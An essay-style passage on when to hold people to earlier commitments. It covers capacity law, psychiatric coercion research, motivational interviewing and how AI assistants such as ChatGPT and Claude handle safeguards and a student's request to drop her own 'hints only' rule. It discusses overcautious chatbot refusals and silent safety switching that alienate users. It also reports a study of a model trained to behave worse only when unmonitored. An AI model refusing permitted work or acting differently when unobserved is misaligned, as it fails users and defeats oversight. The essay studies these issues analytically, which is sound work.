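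To rebut the presumption, they must show on the balance of probabilities that she lacks capacity and that an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain is the cause. The disturbance may be temporary, so drunkenness can count. They can't show this merely by pointing to her age, her appearance, or a condition that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions.

Because the statute says "merely", an unwise decision can still be a reason to look more closely. The Act's code of practice gives the examples of repeated unwise decisions that put someone at significant risk, and of a decision that is obviously irrational or out of character. If the smoker's friend sees her reach for a cigarette after ten days without one, he has a reason to ask about it, but he can't infer from this that she is incapable of deciding. A craving would not normally make her unable to weigh the risks.

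In 2015 the Court of Protection decided a much harder case. A woman known as C had damaged her kidneys with an overdose and was refusing dialysis. She did not want to grow old and poor and live without what she called her "sparkle". Her hospital argued that she could not weigh the relevant information, but Mr Justice MacDonald held that it had not proved she was unable to. Many people would think her reasons shallow or even immoral, but they were her own, and she had used them to weigh her prospects. The court could reach this conclusion only after a detailed inquiry into her reasoning, so presuming that she had capacity did not prevent anyone from checking whether she did.

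Holders can also misuse the presumption to avoid getting involved. A House of Lords committee reviewed the Act in 2014 and found that people in care services widely misunderstood the presumption and sometimes used it to justify leaving vulnerable adults without help. A clinic would be making that mistake if it released Owen from his injections without a word while he was visibly intoxicated.

The Act doesn't govern how an American company chooses which model replies to Ruth, but the company knows far too little about her to meet the Act's standard, which is to establish incapacity on the balance of probabilities. On the invented figures above, if the system flagged her, there would still be an 88 percent chance that she was not at risk. But the flag might easily justify asking her a question.

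### When people feel coerced

Researchers have also studied how people react to unwelcome concern when much more is at stake, during admission to a psychiatric hospital. In the MacArthur Coercion Study in the United States, Charles Lidz and colleagues (1995) interviewed 157 recently admitted patients. They asked whether the patients felt they had influence, control, choice and freedom in coming into the hospital, and whether coming in had been their own idea.

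Patients felt much less coerced if they believed that others had listened to them, treated them fairly and with respect, and acted out of real concern. Researchers call this procedural justice. Threats and force were associated with feeling coerced, but persuasion was not. Legal status did not fully predict whether patients felt coerced, since some voluntary patients did and some legally committed patients did not.

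This suggests that Ruth might not have minded if someone had asked what she meant and listened to the answer. But the interviews can't show that listening reduces the feeling of coercion. Patients who were angry about being in the hospital may have remembered the staff as unfair, and staff may have found it easier to listen to patients who agreed to come in.

Holders who expect gratitude may not get it. For a later paper from the same project, William Gardner and colleagues (1999) interviewed patients again some weeks after admission. About half of those who had at first said they did not need to be in the hospital now said they had needed it. Yet they did not look back on the admission as less coercive, and they were not grateful for it. Similarly, if the smoker's friend ignores what she says and she later decides he was right about the cigarettes, she may still resent how he treated her.

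People can also feel respected when they have been wronged. A charming doctor could talk a competent patient into giving up a right she would have kept if she had known about it, and she might still rate the conversation highly. Procedural justice is good evidence about whether an override is insulting, but it can't settle whether the override was justified.

There is less research on protective interventions by chatbots. Steven Siddals and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used generative AI chatbots for their mental health. Most spoke positively of the chatbots, but some had felt rejected when a safeguard interrupted the conversation while they were vulnerable. This is worse than irritation because it can drive away the people in distress whom the safeguard is meant to help.

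Experiments indicate that the way a chatbot refuses a request matters here too. Joel Wester and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of refusal. People found a brief, unexplained refusal the most frustrating, and generally liked replies that redirected them to something the chatbot could do. Mingqian Zheng and colleagues (2025) showed 480 people different responses to sensitive requests. Giving general information while leaving out dangerous details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The users' actual motives made hardly any difference, so people with harmless reasons were apparently not much more offended than others. This is a little surprising if refusals offend people mainly by suspecting them unfairly.

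None of these studies compared asking the user a question with switching silently. OpenAI could do so by randomly assigning flagged messages that show no sign of immediate danger to one or the other, then asking people whether the reply helped and whether they felt respected.

### Four features that might remove the insult

A check may be less insulting if the person asked for it, if it applies to everyone, if it is open, or if the holder accepts her answer. Three of OpenAI's measures combine these features differently:

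| Measure | Did she ask for it? | Does it apply to everyone? | Is it open? | Does her answer settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching models | No | Only to messages the system flags | Only if she asks | No, because nobody asks her |
| Age prediction | No | Restrictions apply only to accounts that look underage | Yes, in her settings | Yes, if a selfie confirms it |
| Trusted contact | Yes | Only to people who sign up | Yes, when she signs up | No, because the company decides |

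The last measure dates from May 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026) explains that an adult user can name one friend, relative or carer. ChatGPT may alert this person if automated systems and trained reviewers find that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that raises a serious safety concern. An alert reveals the user's state of mind to someone she knows, which is far more intrusive than switching her to another model. But she would have much less reason to feel insulted, because she chose both the arrangement and the person.

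A request answers the objection because the check then expresses the person's own judgment about herself. When the smoker's friend asks the question she told him to ask, he repeats her doubt rather than adding his own. But people have to make the request in advance, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that setting up a trusted contact may be difficult for someone already in a crisis.

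A check that everyone has to pass implies nothing about any one person. Carla has no reason to take GAMSTOP's telephone call personally, since every gambler who wants to end an exclusion has to make it. But a universal check can still offend a whole group. The excluded gamblers in Canada who disliked the word "mandatory" were objecting to a rule that would have applied to all of them. Universal checks can also lose their effect through repetition. ChatGPT could ask every user about suicide every evening without singling anyone out, but users would get used to the question and it would soon become useless.

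**Openness.** OpenAI could have shown Ruth a notice explaining that a different model had replied because her message suggested distress. This might have offended her more at the time than the silent switch did, because she would have learned what the system had inferred. But without the notice, she couldn't correct the system if it had misjudged her, and users who discovered the switching themselves were angry about the secrecy as well as the switch.

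A newer measure makes openness harder. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. In its own tests, the notes improved responses to risky conversations, and users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without them. These results are reassuring about quality, but people who don't know that a note exists can't object to its contents. If a note wrongly recorded that Ruth had been suicidal in March, it could affect how ChatGPT interpreted her message about the funeral in May. She should be able to see the note and dispute it.

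If the system had asked Ruth what she meant, she could have said she was dreading the funeral, and it could have gone back to the eulogy. Daniel Groll's *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012) helps explain why accepting her answer matters. It distinguishes treating someone's will as settling what to do from treating it as one more fact about what would be good for her. A holder who asks, listens sympathetically and then does what he had already planned is treating her will in the second way.

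Accepting the person's answer matters more than the other three features. Suppose the smoker had asked her friend to question her, and he put the same question openly to everyone whose cigarettes he was holding, but kept their cigarettes whatever they answered. She would be right to feel that he had not taken her seriously. Now suppose she had never asked to be questioned and he singled her out because she looked upset, but gave her the packet as soon as she said she no longer wanted to quit. That does not seem like much of an insult.

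The holder can't always accept the first answer. Some people who intend to kill themselves deny it, and the risk of death justifies asking for better evidence. If a friend still has specific reasons to worry after Ruth answers, he may ask again or stay with her, but he should tell her those reasons so that she can respond.

When the friend accepts the smoker's answer, he should also remember it. If she tells him on Monday that she has given up on quitting, and he asks her again on Tuesday and Wednesday, he implies that he didn't believe her. Likewise, once Ruth has explained that she meant the funeral, the system should let her finish the eulogy without asking again, unless she writes something that gives it a new reason for concern.

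## Motivational interviewing: how to discuss a change of goal

When the smoker's friend asks whether she has given up on quitting, his wording may affect her answer. Counselors have studied this problem for decades. Motivational interviewing is a counseling method for people who are of two minds about a change, such as drinking less or taking a medication. The American psychologist William Miller first described it in 1983 and developed it with Stephen Rollnick. They hold that the choice is always the client's, but they designed the method to move people toward change.

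Suppose Joan asked a counselor at an alcohol clinic in January to help her stop drinking for good. In April she says she is giving up that goal. The counselor is trained to strengthen Joan's resolve, but doesn't yet know whether Joan still wants to stop.

### The techniques

A US government manual, SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), divides the conversation into four overlapping processes. The counselor builds a working relationship with the client, agrees with her on a specific behavior to discuss, draws out her own reasons for changing it, and helps her make a plan once she is ready.

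Throughout, the counselor listens for two kinds of statement. Change talk favors the change ("I have to stop drinking"), and sustain talk favors carrying on as before ("I'd lose all my friends"). She asks open questions, which need more than a yes or no, and follows each with two or three reflections. A reflection restates what the client said or guesses at what she meant. The counselor also affirms particular strengths and efforts, and she asks permission before giving information. Joan's conversation might go like this:

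1. Joan says she has had enough of not drinking. The counselor asks, "What's been happening?" This open question lets Joan start wherever she likes.
2. Joan explains that her colleagues go to the pub on Fridays while she sits at home. "Fridays have got lonely," says the counselor. This is a reflection, and Joan corrects it. She isn't lonely, she says, but she feels as if she is being punished.
3. "You've kept this up for eleven weeks, and you came to talk to me before having a drink." This affirms Joan's effort. It also steers her slightly, because it praises her for not drinking.
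4. "Do you no longer want to stop, or do you still want to and find it too hard?" This is a voluntariness check rather than a standard technique, and it makes both answers equally easy to give. Joan says she doesn't want to go back to how she was, but can't see why it has to be never.
5. "Could I tell you something about drinking again after a break?" The counselor has asked permission, and Joan agrees. The counselor says that Joan's tolerance has probably fallen, so her old amount would affect her more, and asks what she makes of that.
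6. Joan says she would stick to two glasses, then admits that she said the same last summer. "You'd like your Fridays back, and you remember last summer." This is a double-sided reflection. The manual advises putting the change talk second, to reinforce it. A neutral counselor would have no reason to prefer that order.
7. "It's your decision. What would you like to do?" The counselor acknowledges Joan's autonomy and asks for her next step. Joan wants to think about it until next week.

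The fourth question was useful because Joan's answer fitted neither of the obvious possibilities. She no longer aims to never drink, but she still doesn't want to drink the way she used to.

If a client answers a question about next steps with sustain talk, SAMHSA advises the counselor to return to drawing out reasons for change. SAMHSA treats reluctance as ordinary ambivalence, which is kinder than calling it denial. But if the counselor treats every reason Joan gives for drinking as one side of her ambivalence, Joan can never show that she has made up her mind. Feinberg's rule against circular reasoning applies here too.

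In Miller and Rollnick's *Understanding Motivational Interviewing*, Miller describes "coming alongside" a client who doesn't want to change, for example by agreeing with a smoker that smoking may be so important to her that she needs to continue. He adds that things sometimes turn around once the counselor stops struggling. The manual also lists "It's really up to you" among the ways to respond to sustain talk. So Joan can't tell from these words whether the counselor is releasing her or trying another technique. The counselor should say them only if she is prepared to accept Joan's decision.

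### When to stay neutral

Miller (2012), in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, asks counselors to decide consciously whether to steer a client toward one outcome. He distinguishes equanimity, a calm and accepting manner that suits every conversation, from equipoise, a decision not to favor either outcome. He would stay neutral with someone deciding whether to have children, but he would steer a man who injects a mixture of heroin and methamphetamine, or someone who drives drunk. He is less sure about an adolescent deciding whether to use condoms, though he leans toward steering.

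For doubtful cases, Miller recommends a test from his colleague Terri Moyers. The counselor imagines a waitress who works ten hours a day on her feet and whose taxes help pay the counselor's salary, and asks whether she would accept the counselor having no opinion. The test works well for the drunk driver, who endangers other people, perhaps including the waitress. It works less well for Joan, because paying taxes doesn't entitle anyone to decide whether a competent adult may drink.

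Joan's own request in January is a better reason for the counselor to steer, but that request may no longer hold if Joan has given up her goal. The counselor should stay neutral until she knows whether Joan still wants to stop, and then steer only if Joan does. This fits Miller's account, in which a counselor can be neutral only about a particular goal and decides whether to be neutral once that goal is clear. When a client withdraws her goal, the counselor has reason to decide again.

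The counselor's neutrality can also be uncomfortable for the client. Joan might ask, "What would you do?" The UNC School of Medicine (2025) suggests that people often ask this to escape the discomfort of being undecided. It advises the counselor to acknowledge that discomfort and explain her choice not to take sides.

### The charge of covert steering

Black and Forsberg (2020), in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, argue that motivational interviewing may manipulate people. A counselor who encourages only the statements that favor one outcome may keep the client from considering good reasons against it. They also doubt that counselors can use the method's principles of autonomy and compassion to decide which goals to pursue. A bookmaker could use the method to encourage a thrill-seeker to place the large bets he already wants to make. A compassionate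 cancer doctor could steer a patient toward another round of chemotherapy that isn't in her interest.

Miller and Rollnick (2009) wrote in *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not* that the method draws out a person's own arguments for change and doesn't trick anyone. They said it can't create motivation where there is none. They added that the change must be in the client's interest, and that using the method to sell products or recruit research participants would be unethical. Miller also regards autonomy as something people already have, which a counselor can acknowledge or ignore but can't give them.

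That last point doesn't answer the charge, because a salesman's customers also make their own choices, and Miller and Rollnick still object to using the method on them. The claim that counselors can't create motivation is doubtful too. To explain why the method works, Miller cites research showing that people who argue for a position on something important, without feeling coerced, tend to move toward it. If so, the arguing itself may leave a person more motivated than she was.

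Elsewhere the founders rely more on openness, which is a better defense. Rollnick says he would feel no need to disguise advice. He would ask permission before giving it and emphasize that the choice is the client's. Miller (2012), in *Comments on “MI in Equipoise”*, accepts that therapists can influence decisions and notes that people worry more about this when the client is unaware of it. Joan surely knows that an alcohol clinic would like her not to drink, but she probably doesn't know that her counselor is choosing which of her sentences to repeat.

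Covert steering is especially awkward during a voluntariness check, because Feinberg counts subtle manipulation among the defects that make a choice less voluntary. If the counselor steers Joan while finding out what she wants, her decision to keep her goal may be less voluntary than her request to drop it. Black and Forsberg concede that motivational interviewing may be better than the alternatives, and want counselors to discuss frankly when its benefits justify the risk of manipulation.

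### How counselors affect what clients say

*Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* examined 66 sessions with patients who had schizophrenia. When a therapist's question pointed toward not taking medication, patients spoke against taking it ("sustain talk") 58 percent of the time and in favor of it ("change talk") 8 percent of the time. After a two-sided question, the figures were 19 and 36 percent. The other replies were neutral. The direction of a question predicted the answer well, though therapists may have asked about stopping medication mainly when patients had already brought it up. Patients may have favored medication after two-sided questions because they leaned that way, or because they guessed what the therapist hoped to hear.

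*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) combined 36 studies with 3,025 participants. Counselors who used more of the method's techniques heard more change talk (a correlation of 0.55) but also more sustain talk (0.40). Both figures come from counts of statements, so longer sessions may have inflated them. With proportions instead of counts, the correlation between the techniques and change talk fell to 0.11. Clients with a higher proportion of change talk later reduced their risky behavior somewhat more (0.16), and clients with more sustain talk did worse (0.19). These correlations are weak, and people who are about to change anyway probably talk differently.

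A randomized trial gives better evidence that steering matters. In New Zealand, Sellman and colleagues (2001) added either motivational interviewing or nondirective counseling to the usual treatment for alcohol dependence. Six months later, the motivational interviewing group had less heavy drinking than the nondirective group. The nondirective group did no better than people who received only the usual treatment.

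Pressing a client too soon can backfire, however. Miller and Rollnick describe a trial whose manual required counselors to finish every session with a plan for change, whether or not the client was ready. About two-thirds of the clients stayed almost entirely off drugs for a year. The rest went on using, and their commitment had dropped to zero when planning began.

### How much behavior changes

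The fourth edition of Miller and Rollnick's *Motivational Interviewing* counts more than 2,000 controlled trials involving the method. The largest review here, Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs, or both?* (2023), covers 93 trials with 22,776 people. Of the two smaller reviews, *The effectiveness of psychosocial interventions for reducing problematic substance use* covers homeless people, and *Motivational Interviewing in Pediatric Obesity* (Kao, Ling and colleagues, 2023) covers children with obesity. The table gives average improvements in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another.

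| Behavior | Improvement | Could be due to chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Substance use, just after counseling, against no counseling | 0.48 | No |
| The same, short-term follow-up | 0.20 | No |
| The same, medium-term follow-up | 0.12 | No |
| Substance use, medium-term, against usual treatment | 0.12 | No |
| Substance use, medium-term, against another active treatment | 0.08 | Yes |
| Substance use among homeless people | 0.27 | Yes |
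| Children's fruit and vegetable eating | 0.10 | Yes |

An improvement of 0.12 means that about 55 percent of the counseled group would do better than the average person in the other group, compared with 50 percent if counseling had no effect. Cochrane has little confidence in most of these figures because many of the trials had weaknesses and their results varied widely.

A method whose lasting effects are this small on average can't be overriding many people's wills, which makes the charge of manipulation less alarming. But a small influence could still determine what someone as evenly divided as Joan chooses.

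### Weighing pros and cons

The counselor could try to avoid influencing Joan by giving both sides equal attention. In 1772, Benjamin Franklin advised a friend with a hard decision to list the pros and cons over several days and cross out those of equal weight. In the modern version, called a decisional balance, the client considers the advantages and disadvantages of changing and of carrying on. Miller recommends it for counselors who have chosen to stay neutral.

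A decisional balance may not be neutral in its effects. *Confessions of a Recovering Trainer / What about Decisional Balance?* (Miller, 2013) summarizes a research review by Miller and Gary Rose. Among people who had not yet decided to change, a decisional balance either made no difference or lowered their commitment. Among people who had already decided, it tended to strengthen commitment, perhaps because they defended their decision to themselves.

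*Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes two of the trials, both with American college students. In one, 131 students with alcohol problems discussed the pros and cons, wrote them down, or did neither, and the three groups later drank about the same amount. In the other, with 509 participants, motivational interviewing improved every measure of drinking after a month, but adding a decisional balance removed the benefit. The researchers suspected that the exercise had reminded students of what they liked about drinking.

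In four experiments about people's real goals, Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2012) found that considering the good and bad consequences lowered commitment in people who were still deliberating and raised it in people who had decided. The problem may extend beyond drinking. *Motivational Interviewing to Improve the Uptake of Colorectal Cancer Screening* suggests that exploring mixed feelings may have made some people more reluctant to have the test.

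Even a neutral question may therefore change the decision the counselor wants to assess. If Joan is undecided, a conversation about her reasons for stopping may push her toward keeping her goal, while a balanced one may push her toward dropping it. The counselor can't find out what Joan wants before discussing it with her, because Joan may still be working that out as they talk.

Lower commitment is not always a bad result, though. The researchers in the alcohol trials wanted people to drink less, so they had reason to count lower commitment as a failure. But if Joan made her promise in January without considering what she would miss, a balanced discussion may leave her less committed and better informed. Miller notes little experimental evidence on whether the exercise helps people reach a decision or regret it less. Those outcomes would be more relevant here than how much people drink.

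The counselor can limit her influence by asking about the goal before discussing reasons for or against it, as she did in the fourth step. A single question may have much less effect than the longer exercises tested in the trials. If Joan says she has decided, the counselor can accept that without making her list the pros and cons. If she is undecided, the counselor can ask, "Would you like me to remind you why you stopped, or help you look at both sides?" This lets Joan choose how the counselor influences her. Joan could also have made that choice in January, by asking the counselor to argue for abstinence if she ever wavered.

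### Chatbots that deliver the method

Motivational interviewing is hard to learn. Miller once taught a two-day workshop to 22 probation officers, who believed afterward that they had improved markedly. Recordings showed only slight improvement, and their clients produced no more change talk than before. In a later trial with 140 professionals, only those who had both feedback on recordings and coaching in addition to a workshop changed how their clients talked. The smoker's friend would do better to ask one honest question and listen to the answer than attempt the whole method.

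Language models seem to learn the techniques more easily. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) rated ten models on a standard scale of fidelity to the method, where scores above 3.5 count as fair and scores above 4 as good. All ten were fair to good on 96 conversations that the researchers had written. The researchers then tested the best three (Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, all now more than a year old) on 34 transcripts from real clinics and concluded that models can reach good proficiency there too.

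High scores for following the method of motivational interviewing don't show that clients benefit. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 106 smokers talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o, typically for about 19 minutes. An automated assessment found that 98 percent of the chatbot's statements followed the method, a higher share than for human counselors, but participants rated its empathy below that of typical human counselors. A week later, participants' confidence that they could quit had risen by an average of 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

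The study had no comparison group, and the researchers mostly selected people with low confidence, whose scores would probably have risen somewhat anyway. Confidence is still worth measuring, because people sometimes abandon a goal they want just because they think they can't reach it. *New Doc on the Block*, a review of AI systems that deliver motivational interviewing, found 15 studies, mostly early tests, with only three of them randomized.

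None of these figures measures how a chatbot would treat someone who had thought it over and preferred to go on smoking. Ali and colleagues built theirs to move undecided smokers toward quitting, and they counted a high proportion of change talk as a sign of success. A second model checks each reply for possible harm, which may include a suggestion to smoke, and makes the chatbot try again if it finds any. This is sensible for smokers who want help quitting, but it could make the chatbot less likely to accept a considered decision to continue.

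Developers could test for this with simulated smokers, which Ali and colleagues already used to refine the chatbot. Half would still want to quit but be having a bad evening, and half would have calmly abandoned the goal. The developers could then count how often the chatbot correctly identifies which kind of smoker it is talking to, and how often it keeps drawing out reasons to quit from someone who has already given a clear answer.

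## An AI assistant asked to drop a commitment

Developers build a counseling chatbot around one goal, such as quitting smoking. A general-purpose assistant helps with almost anything, so a user who wants it to hold her to a goal has to tell it which goal and how firmly.

Suppose Hana, a twenty-year-old physics student, has an exam on Friday. Three weeks ago she told an AI assistant to give her only hints on practice problems until the exam, "even if I beg". At midnight on Monday she is tired, four problem sets behind and stuck on a question about a rolling cylinder. She asks for the full solution.

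Hana may be lapsing, and will wish in the morning that she had worked through the problem herself. She may have given up on a good grade and just want to finish the set. Or she may have changed her method without changing her goal. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals that serve as means to an end, longer commitments, and abstract values, and notes that people often keep a goal while changing the means. Hana's rule about hints was only a means to doing well on Friday. With four sets left, she may have decided that reading solutions will now teach her more than struggling alone.

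She could be right. In 1985 the psychologists John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that algebra students learned faster by studying worked examples than by solving similar problems themselves. Later research found that this advantage shrinks, and can reverse, as learners become more skilled. So even a holder who cares only about Hana's exam can't assume she is better off without the full solution.

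### The developers' written rules

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document describing how they want their models to behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Anthropic's model Claude to weigh a user's autonomy and her wellbeing. Autonomy here means her right to decide things within her own life. If she wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it her way. Wellbeing means her long-term flourishing as well as what she wants at the moment, and Claude should care about it without being paternalistic.

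Their passage on reliance comes closest to Hana's case. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but that changes if she has said she wants to improve her abilities. Hana said much the same three weeks ago. Claude therefore has a reason not to hand over the solution without comment, although her autonomy is a reason to give it to her in the end.

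Askell and colleagues also want Claude to be more careful with instructions that unlock unusual behavior than with instructions that make it more cautious. This principle is a poor reason to refuse Hana, even if her rule made the assistant more cautious and dropping it counts as unlocking something. Their examples concern requests that might be dangerous, such as questions about overdoses from someone who may not be the nurse she claims to be, while Claude would normally give anyone the solution to a mechanics problem.

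OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then instructions from users. When two instructions from the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. Read literally, this rule gives Hana the solution, because she wrote both of her instructions. The rule suits someone who asks for a formal letter and then decides she would prefer a friendly one, but Hana's first instruction was about how to treat her later ones. OpenAI also wants its models to respect the intent behind an instruction, and by "even if I beg" Hana meant that begging shouldn't count.

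OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on using past conversations and memories as evidence of what people want. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) had already introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, so a younger Hana might be treated differently.

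Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged from the old version. By his account, the model should now check with a user who might not endorse her own request on reflection. He quotes a passage that closely fits Hana's case, about a user who might later regret sending an angry email or recognize that a harder choice serves her deeper commitments. The model can raise such points and help her think, but it must not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision she has already made.

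That passage allows the assistant to ask Hana a question but not to refuse her because of a forecast. Someone who wanted to refuse her could instead cite the decision she made three weeks ago, when she told the assistant what to do on a night like this one. The passage doesn't address whether that decision still stands, which is the problem the Russian heir's wife faced. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Hana's request would be a good difficult case to include.

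### Where Hana keeps the rule

How firmly an instruction binds Hana depends on where she types it. Both companies generally give developers' instructions more weight than users'. If her university had set up the assistant as a tutor and told it to give only hints, her request at midnight would not override that. Askell and colleagues point out that one person can be both developer and user. If Hana can program, she could write the rule into a small app and then use it as an ordinary user. She could still remove the rule, but she would have to edit the code.

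A rule Hana types into an ordinary chat is less reliable. OpenAI warned in the 2025 document that when a conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system drops part of it, and the user may not know which part. After three weeks of physics, the assistant may no longer have her instruction. She can also open a new chat, where the rule won't apply unless the assistant's memory feature has saved it.

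Companies also offer a ready-made version of her rule. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025 that guides students with questions and hints, and Anthropic and Google released similar modes that year. At launch, students could turn ChatGPT's study mode on or off during a conversation, and OpenAI gave parents and teachers no way to lock it.

A switch like this lets Hana release herself from the commitment without anyone having to interpret what she wants. But it works the same way whether she is lapsing or changing her method, and whether she wants one solution or an end to the whole plan. If the mode stays off until she turns it back on, one bad night can end an arrangement she meant to keep until Friday.

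The arrangement is probably worth keeping. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, some of whom practiced math with one of two chatbots built on GPT-4. One gave answers freely, and the other followed teachers' guidance and gave hints. On practice problems, students with the unrestricted version did 48 percent better than students without a chatbot, and those with the hint version did 127 percent better. On a later exam without any chatbot, the students who had used the unrestricted version scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had a chatbot, while the hint group scored about the same as those who had never had one. But these students had their chatbot in every practice session, so getting one solution on a Monday night can't lower Hana's score by anything like 17 percent.

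### How models respond to pressure

Hana might ask more than once. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested what happens when someone keeps arguing. They used a language model to write 250 scenarios in which a person has a long-term goal and an immediate preference that would undermine it, such as avoiding injury while wanting extreme workouts. One copy of Qwen3 235B played an adviser working toward the goal. Another copy played the person and argued for the preference over ten rounds. A third model judged after each round whether the adviser had given in.

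Kelley and Riedl found that each further round of argument multiplied the odds of the adviser giving way by about 1.4 (a regression coefficient of 0.35). Describing the person's age, job and personality to the adviser made no clear difference. But when the person also argued from her own experiences and feelings, the odds were about 4.6 times as high as with ordinary arguments. So if Hana moves from asking for the solution to describing what her parents gave up to pay for her degree, a model like this one becomes more likely to give in, even though she has said nothing new about whether the solution would help her.

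The test probably exaggerates how easily the adviser gives way. In its instructions, the researchers explained why an agreeable answer was tempting and told it to consider the person's immediate concerns as well as her goal. They also ran the ten-round test on only one model, now more than a year old, and no real people took part.

A more basic limitation is that the simulated person still wanted the goal each time, so every scenario was a lapse. A model that never gave way would have got a perfect score, even if it would also have refused everyone who had sincerely changed their mind. None of the simulated people had asked in advance to be refused, either. Like the test suggested for smoking chatbots, a test for Hana's case would need requests from people who are lapsing and from people who have sincerely changed their minds. Half of the conversations would include an instruction like hers.

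In shorter tests with nine models, Kelley and Riedl compared replies written with and without a description of the user. When users asked for personal advice, the judge rated the personalized reply more emotionally validating in 66 percent of pairs, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27 percent. The description thus made replies to these requests warmer and more likely to question the user's assumptions, but in debates it made the models more open to the user's position.

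The researchers' explanation is that personal details make a model more independent when it acts as an adviser and more accommodating when it acts as a peer. If so, Hana should set up her assistant as a tutor rather than a study companion. But they count the 250 goal scenarios as a peer setting, even though the model was instructed to help a client reach a goal, which sounds a lot like advising. I do not expect the word "tutor" alone to keep an assistant firm through ten rounds of pleading.

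People's preferences can also shift with the goal they have in mind. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of people who bring personal questions to language models, participants chose between a reply from an ordinary model and one from a version trained to act less like an oracle. By default, they chose the less oracle-like reply 46 percent of the time, but those thinking about self-discovery chose it 53 percent of the time. The difference is small, and the second figure is only just distinguishable from an even split. Still, it suggests that training models on what users like in the moment will produce models that give answers a little too readily, and that reminding Hana of her goal could slightly change what she asks for.

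Ordinary tests can also miss a model that favors instant gratification only in certain circumstances. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to recommend quick fixes with long-term drawbacks, but only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its replies. Ten techniques for drawing out the habit exposed it no more often than in a control model without it. Retraining just 5 percent of the parameters on examples of the habit did distinguish the two models, because the one that already had the habit picked it up faster. Since the researchers created the habit, the result doesn't show how many commercial assistants have one. But it does mean that a company can't learn how its assistant will treat Hana at midnight just by trying a few sample requests.

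### Judging tiredness from text

Fatigue is on Feinberg's list of temporary distortions, so an assistant that could detect it might seem better placed to judge Hana's request. Researchers have found some usable signals of impairment. Aditya Joshi and colleagues (2015) trained software on tweets whose writers had tagged themselves as drunk or sober, and found that wording and style helped to tell the two groups of tweets apart. But people who announce publicly that they are drunk may not write like people trying to hide it. The same year, Luca Giancardo and colleagues measured how long people held down each key, and used this to distinguish their typing when they had just woken in the night from their typing when rested.

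A chatbot receives only the finished message, so to use the second method it would need software that recorded Hana's typing. That is more intrusive than necessary, since the assistant could learn that she is tired at midnight by checking the time or asking her.

Knowing that Hana is tired would not help much anyway, because most students doing problem sets at that hour are tired, whether or not they are lapsing. Suppose a tiredness detector flagged 90 percent of students who were lapsing and 80 percent of those with a good reason to want the solution. If the two groups were equally large, a flag would raise the chance of a lapse from 50 percent to only 53 percent. These rates are invented, but any tiredness detector will have this problem in exam week. It would be more useful to know what Hana has already tried and what she thinks she would learn from the solution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach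 to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation".

If Hana shows signs of serious distress, however, such as writing that she hasn't slept for two days or sees no point in going on, the assistant should ask about that and leave the cylinder for later. Such a message is a reason to worry about her safety, whatever it implies about her commitment to hints. False alarms are a real drawback here, as ChatGPT's users found when it switched them to a different model.

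### Four possible replies

The assistant could give Hana the solution immediately. It could ask her one open question and then give it to her if she still wants it. It could make her wait until morning, if she had asked for that in advance, or it could refuse until Friday.

| Reply | If she is lapsing | If she has a good reason |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | She loses the practice | She gets what she needs |
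| One question, then release | She may reconsider | She spends a few seconds answering |
| A wait until morning | She probably sleeps and tries again | She loses an evening's work |
| Refusal until Friday | She keeps to hints or uses another tool | She loses four days or uses another tool |

The stakes are low in every row. Suppose she would lose the equivalent of 30 minutes of useful practice by reading the solution if she is lapsing, and would lose an hour by being refused if she has a good reason. By the error-cost rule from the firearm lists, the assistant should refuse only if the chance of a lapse is above 60 / (30 + 60), or 67 percent. If it could instead ask a question that takes 15 seconds to answer and stops half of lapses, asking would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a lapse was above about 2 percent.

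Refusing can still be worthwhile even though Hana could open another assistant. Suppose half of the students who met a refusal did so, and it took them a minute. The refusal would prevent only half of the harm from lapses, but it would also do much less harm to students with good reasons, since half of them would lose only that minute. The threshold would stay at about 67 percent, and the decision would matter less. However, the other assistant wouldn't have Hana's plan, so it wouldn't return her to hints on Tuesday.

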